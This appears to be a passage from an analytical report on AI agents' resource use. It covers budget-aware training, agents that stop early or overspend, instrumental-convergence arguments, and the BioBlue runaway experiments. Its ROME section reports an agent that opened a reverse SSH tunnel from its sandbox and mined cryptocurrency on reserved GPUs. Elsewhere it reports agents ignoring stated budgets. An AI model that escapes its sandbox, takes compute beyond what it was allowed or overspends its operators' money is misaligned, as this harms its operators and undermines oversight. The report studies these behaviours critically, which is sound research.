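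1 + 0.5 × tanh(1 − calls/reference),

where tanh is a function that levels off at −1 and 1. With a reference of 4 calls, the reward is 1.23 for 2 calls, 1.00 for 4, 0.62 for 8, 0.52 for 12 and 0.50 for 20. The charge therefore nearly vanishes for a run that is already far over its reference. In principle, such a run has little reason to stop while an answer is still possible, but the trained models rarely got that far.

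Ye and colleagues also tested a prompt that states a limit on calls, which allows a direct comparison between telling an agent about a budget and charging it. These are the results for the 9-billion-parameter model on GAIA.

| Version of the model | Right answers | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.2% | 8.26 |
| Budget stated in the prompt | 35.4% | 8.50 |
| Trained with OTC's reward | 40.6% | 5.01 |
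| Trained with CARE-PO, low effort | 39.8% | 3.42 |
| Trained with CARE-PO, high effort | 43.8% | 4.44 |

Stating a budget did not reduce calls, and the model got fewer answers right. Charging for calls cut them by 59% at low effort, with almost no change in accuracy. It cut calls by 51% and 39% for the other two model sizes, and both models became more accurate.

Over half of the saving at low effort came from runs that had previously reached the limit of 20 calls, and nearly all of those runs had failed. Repeated calls at the end of a run, which often continued until that limit, accounted for a third of the saving. The charge also removed some useful calls. On four sets of simpler questions, the same model called tools about a quarter as often and got fewer answers right on every set, with accuracy on one falling from 75.8% to 63.2%.

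### Stopping too early

An agent can also give up while it still has plenty of budget, as the two Claude agents did even though Kirgis and colleagues had encouraged them to use what remained. On PostTrainBench, a test in which agents train small language models, somebody had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time was up, according to a leaderboard note the researchers cite. They suspect that agents learned from human writing how much people get done in an hour, and don't realize how much more they can do.

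Seeing a price may have discouraged GPT-5.4 from buying research in EcoAgent-Bench. On 45 of the 115 questions that needed deep research, it reported that it had too little evidence without buying the research, though its budget would have covered it. Unspent budget was worth nothing after the task, so saving it had no benefit unless the agent gave weight to cost itself. A cautious agent might still decline the research if it doubted that it would help.

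Agents can also stop early without seeing a budget. In *Compiled Agency* (2026), coding agents wrote game-playing programs without being told of any budget or deadline, and most stopped after an amount of text characteristic of the model. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the agent that couldn't see its budget stopped early, and the tracker kept it working longer when the limit was high.

Models given the same budget also differ greatly in how much of it they use. In *WorldLeague* (2026), a test of physical tasks, Gemini had typically used 19% of its budget when it declared an unsuccessful attempt finished, while Qwen and DeepSeek had used about 95%. The underestimates that Lin and colleagues found can't explain stopping early, because an agent that expects the rest of its task to use few resources has more reason to continue.

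Some small models instead wait until their budget runs out before answering. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) describes agents whose source of information kept failing. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters typically answered on their eighth action when told they had 8, and on their sixteenth when told they had 16. With the larger budget, they made about twice as many useless calls and were no more successful. Allowing them to answer without evidence made one of them stop sooner, but when it stopped still didn't depend on what it had found.

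### Missing information, a missing price or indifference

The best evidence that agents spend poorly because they lack information is the coding result with Budget Tracker, where the agent made many more repairs for the same money. The information helped the agent spend its budget better but did not lower the total. Stating a budget without enforcing it or training on it reduced token use by 8% in Nabi and colleagues' experiment and raised tool calls by 3% in Ye and colleagues'. If the agents in the incidents resembled these models, a running total alone would probably not have prevented many large bills.

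The training experiments support Russell's premise that rewarding only right answers leads to unnecessary tool use, since adding a penalty for tool use removed around half of the calls. They give less support to his claim about extremes, because without the penalty Ye and colleagues' agents averaged 8 calls out of a possible 20, and about one run in six reached the limit. Many of the calls that training removed were repetitions that didn't help with the task, so the penalty reduced useless calls as well as sensible use of a resource that had carried no penalty.

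Sonnet and Gemini in EcoAgent-Bench are the clearest cases of agents that ignored a stated cost, because they went over a budget of 90 units when they could have stopped. The model in Nabi and colleagues' experiment overspent by much more but had no good way to stop. Even Sonnet and Gemini did not ignore the budget completely, since they spent more when it was larger. This suggests that users who state a generous limit to be safe risk higher spending, because an agent may treat the limit as an amount it is supposed to spend.

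## Agents that took more resources than their task needed

An agent that treats a generous limit as the amount it should spend is still spending on its assigned job. An older and stronger prediction is that capable agents will also gather resources their current job doesn't need, because money, machines and computing power are useful for almost any goal.

### Why almost any goal favours more resources

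Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to acquire resources and use them efficiently unless something explicitly counteracts this. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he imagines a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. More computing power would help it play better, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it would have a reason to break into computers and rob banks. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk, he says such a system would treat barriers to modifying itself as problems to work around, perhaps by building proxy agents.

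*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) precisely states the instrumental convergence thesis, which Mowshowitz saw at work in the AI Scientist. The thesis is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals, because these raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because people have no drive to file tax returns, even though filing them serves most people's aims. On this view, an agent gathers resources because it works out that they are useful, and more intelligent agents are more likely to work this out.

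How much an agent should gather depends on the size of the job. Suppose a job needs 100 hours of work by one machine, and several machines can share it. Getting each extra machine takes the agent 10 hours, and no work gets done in the meantime. With n machines, the job takes

10 × (n − 1) + 100/n

hours, which is 100 hours with one machine, 60 with two, 53 with three and 55 with four. The agent should therefore get two more machines and then start. If the job needs 10,000 hours, the best number is 32, and if it needs ten minutes, the agent should get none. Bostrom accepts limits of this kind. He writes that agents without a cheap way of acquiring resources may often find it not worth the investment.

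Gathering resources differs from overspending on one task. Russell's prediction covers resources that an agent has no reason to save, but an agent that values money as a means to its goals has a reason not to waste it. Omohundro expects such an agent to divide each resource among its uses so that one more unit would add the same gain in each. The accounting agent's thousands of failed calls therefore count against resource gathering as an explanation, since they used up money that could have served another purpose. Better evidence for it would be an agent that takes something it can't use in its present task, keeps it, and uses it later.

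The behaviour can still be the same under both predictions. Bostrom describes an agent that has to make 32 paperclips and, like Yudkowsky's agent with the cauldron, keeps acquiring resources to make success slightly more certain. It would do this as long as the extra checks had no downside for it and no other action offered more.

Other philosophers doubt that the thesis follows from rationality alone. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to study how an agent with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. Gallow found that such an agent would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving its desires, but would have no better than even odds of choosing to gather resources. One critic replied that gathering resources is supposed to put an agent in a better position later, and that no action in Gallow's models resembles this. If the critic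 is right, the thesis may still hold for agents that plan far ahead, but it applies much less to an agent whose task lasts a few minutes.

### The mining reported during work on ROME

The strongest candidate for real resource gathering appears in *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on ROME, an open-source agent model from a team affiliated with Alibaba. The developers had agents practise software tasks in sandboxes with restricted network access. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining, which earns digital money through large amounts of calculation.

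The developers first suspected a wrong network setting or an intruder. But the violations recurred over several runs, with no clear pattern in time. When the developers compared the firewall's timestamps with their own records, they found that the suspicious traffic consistently occurred during episodes in which an agent was calling tools and running code. The model's logs showed the agent starting the calls that led to the traffic.

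The developers report that an agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside a protected machine that lets an outside computer reach back in. They also found that graphics processors set aside for their own work were mining cryptocurrency, which took computing power away from training and raised its cost. Neither action was prompted or needed for the tasks. The developers conclude that the behaviour emerged as "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use" during reinforcement learning.

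The report attracted wide attention only in March 2026. The headline of Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) says the mining began, but the article's text calls it an attempt. The developers write as if it took place. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the incident to the warning that powerful AIs will have "convergent instrumental goals".

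The developers' phrase is ambiguous because, in Bostrom's sense, an instrumental action helps an agent reach its goal, while a side effect merely happens along the way. The developers don't explain how mining could have helped with a software task, and it is hard to see how it would. They note that the stage of training in which agents work through tasks may last hundreds of seconds. An agent that mined for a few minutes would earn very little, and it would need some way to collect and spend the money before its episode ended. Like the ten-minute job above, such a task gives an agent almost no reason to gather resources. A model could still have picked up a general tendency to seek money earlier in training and acted on it where it wasn't useful.

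It is also unclear which model did the mining. The developers describe the incident in their account of producing training data, when they ran several agent frameworks with different language models. ROME also learned from runs by stronger teacher models, including Claude and a large Qwen model. But the same passage mentions records from reinforcement learning, which suggests it was ROME. If a teacher model was responsible, ROME's reinforcement learning can't have caused the behaviour.

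Another possibility is that the miner was hidden in third-party software. The developers drew their practice tasks from more than 20,000 code repositories. If one of these had pulled in an infected package, mining would have started whenever an agent installed the package or ran its code. The alerts would have coincided with tool use, and the logs would have shown the agent issuing the commands, as they did. Attackers who plant miners on servers often also install a way back in, which could explain the tunnel. This explanation is less likely because the developers chose popular, actively maintained repositories, and they describe the agent as taking the steps proactively.

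Imitation could explain the tunnel more easily than the mining. The training data included terminal sessions from developer forums, some about system administration, and administrators routinely use tunnels to reach remote machines. Mining is much rarer in ordinary software work.

The mining commands would probably show why the mining started, because they normally include the address that receives the earnings. An address linked to known malware would point to an infected package, and one copied from a tutorial would point to imitation. A wallet that the agent had set up for itself would be strong evidence of resource gathering. The developers did not publish the commands, the amount mined or the number of episodes involved. Their account is fairly good evidence that running agents can lead to paid machines being used for unrelated work, but weak evidence that any agent was trying to get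 money.

### Language models that overshoot a target

Controlled experiments avoid the problem of missing logs. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can keep a quantity within bounds over a long run. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, each did every task ten times, with 100 steps per run. At each step the model read a few numbers, replied with how much to consume or harvest, and saw its reward.

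In the simplest task, the model had to keep one internal quantity near a target despite random changes. Consuming more raised the quantity, and if it was already too high, the model only had to wait. Both models mostly managed this. A harder version had two independent quantities, each with a target of 100. In another task, the model could harvest up to 10 units per step, split between two resources, and each extra unit of a resource brought less reward the more of it the model already had. Some runs of that task included a hint that balancing the two would earn more reward.

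Both models often failed when there were two quantities to manage. The table shows five of the failures that Pihlakas and Kuriakose published.

| Task | Model | Failure sets in | State after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two targets | GPT-4o mini | Step 8, and faster from step 31 | One quantity 10,978 above its target |
| Two targets | GPT-4o mini | Step 42 | One quantity 227 above its target |
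| Two targets | GPT-4o mini | Step 67 | One quantity 131 above its target |
| Two resources, no hint | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Step 11 | 1,076 of one resource, 154 of the other |
| Two resources, with hint | GPT-4o mini | Step 6 | 1,105 of one resource, 125 of the other |

In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report that a model that has started to fail usually doesn't recover. They write that a hint improved results considerably but didn't end the failures, and that some runs succeeded to the end. They chose their examples to illustrate kinds of failure and published no overall failure rates, though readers can count the failures in the raw data. The failures began well before the history filled the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. They also point to Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business in which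 every model had runs that derailed, again with no clear link to a full context window.

The runaway quantities look like what Russell predicts, but the cause must be different. Here the objective included the quantity that ran away, and the reward fell when that quantity moved too far from its target, so a model that was good at maximizing the reward would have stopped eating. In the worst run, GPT-4o mini kept the other quantity within about ten units of its target in all the published steps, so it could still read the numbers and respond to them.

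Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several explanations. They suggest that models fall back on maximizing when they are uncertain, because reinforcement learning usually rewards more of something. They also suggest that training adds up different rewards linearly, which would make it optimal to put everything into one of them, as in the homework problem where one worker did all the work. The second explanation fits the harvesting task, where the models ended up giving all 10 units to a single resource, but it doesn't explain why a model would eat 325 units in one step when the right amount was zero.

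Their explanation that models copy the pattern of their own recent actions fits better. In the worst run, GPT-4o mini consumed 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 units in successive steps, and its consumption was still rising by 5 each step when it reached 325. In the harvesting task with the hint, it shifted one unit per step from an even split until it gave everything to one resource, then stayed there for the rest of the run. Claude did nearly the same without the hint, with a short pause at nine to one. The models seem to be continuing a number sequence until something stops them, much as a long loop of identical tool calls may lead an agent to keep repeating the call.

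A simple experiment could check this by showing a model only the current numbers at each step. Pihlakas and Kuriakose note that the models didn't strictly need the message history for these tasks. Without the history, a model would have no earlier pattern to copy, so any remaining runaway consumption would need another explanation.

The results of the sustainable harvesting task are also evidence against a general tendency to acquire resources. Food regrew more slowly if the model took too much. Claude harvested too much, although it never used up the stock, while GPT-4o mini let the stock grow to its maximum and then harvested too little. Pihlakas and colleagues cite another experiment in which language models playing slot machines went bankrupt substantially more often when they could choose their own targets and bet sizes, an outcome that an agent trying to accumulate money would have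 avoided.

### Separating acquisition from heavy use

High consumption alone doesn't show that an agent was gathering resources. In early July 2026, OpenAI's agents overloaded a shared internal service and caused an outage, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*. The agent on DN42 rented oversized AWS machines, but it rented them for its scan.

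The behavior in BioBlue is more probably imitation than resource gathering. The cause of ROME's behavior is still unclear, though a by-product of training or an infected package seems at least as likely as a plan to earn money. Resource gathering would be easier to recognize in an experiment that offered agents something useless for their current task, such as credits for a faster machine. Half of the agents would know that the credits would help in a larger second task, and the other half would know that there was no second task. Agents that took credits only when they expected the second task would be gathering resources for the reason Omohundro and Bostrom give. If both groups took credits equally often, habit would be a better explanation. Charging a small fee for each credit would also show whether the agents stopped once the credits cost more than they were worth.
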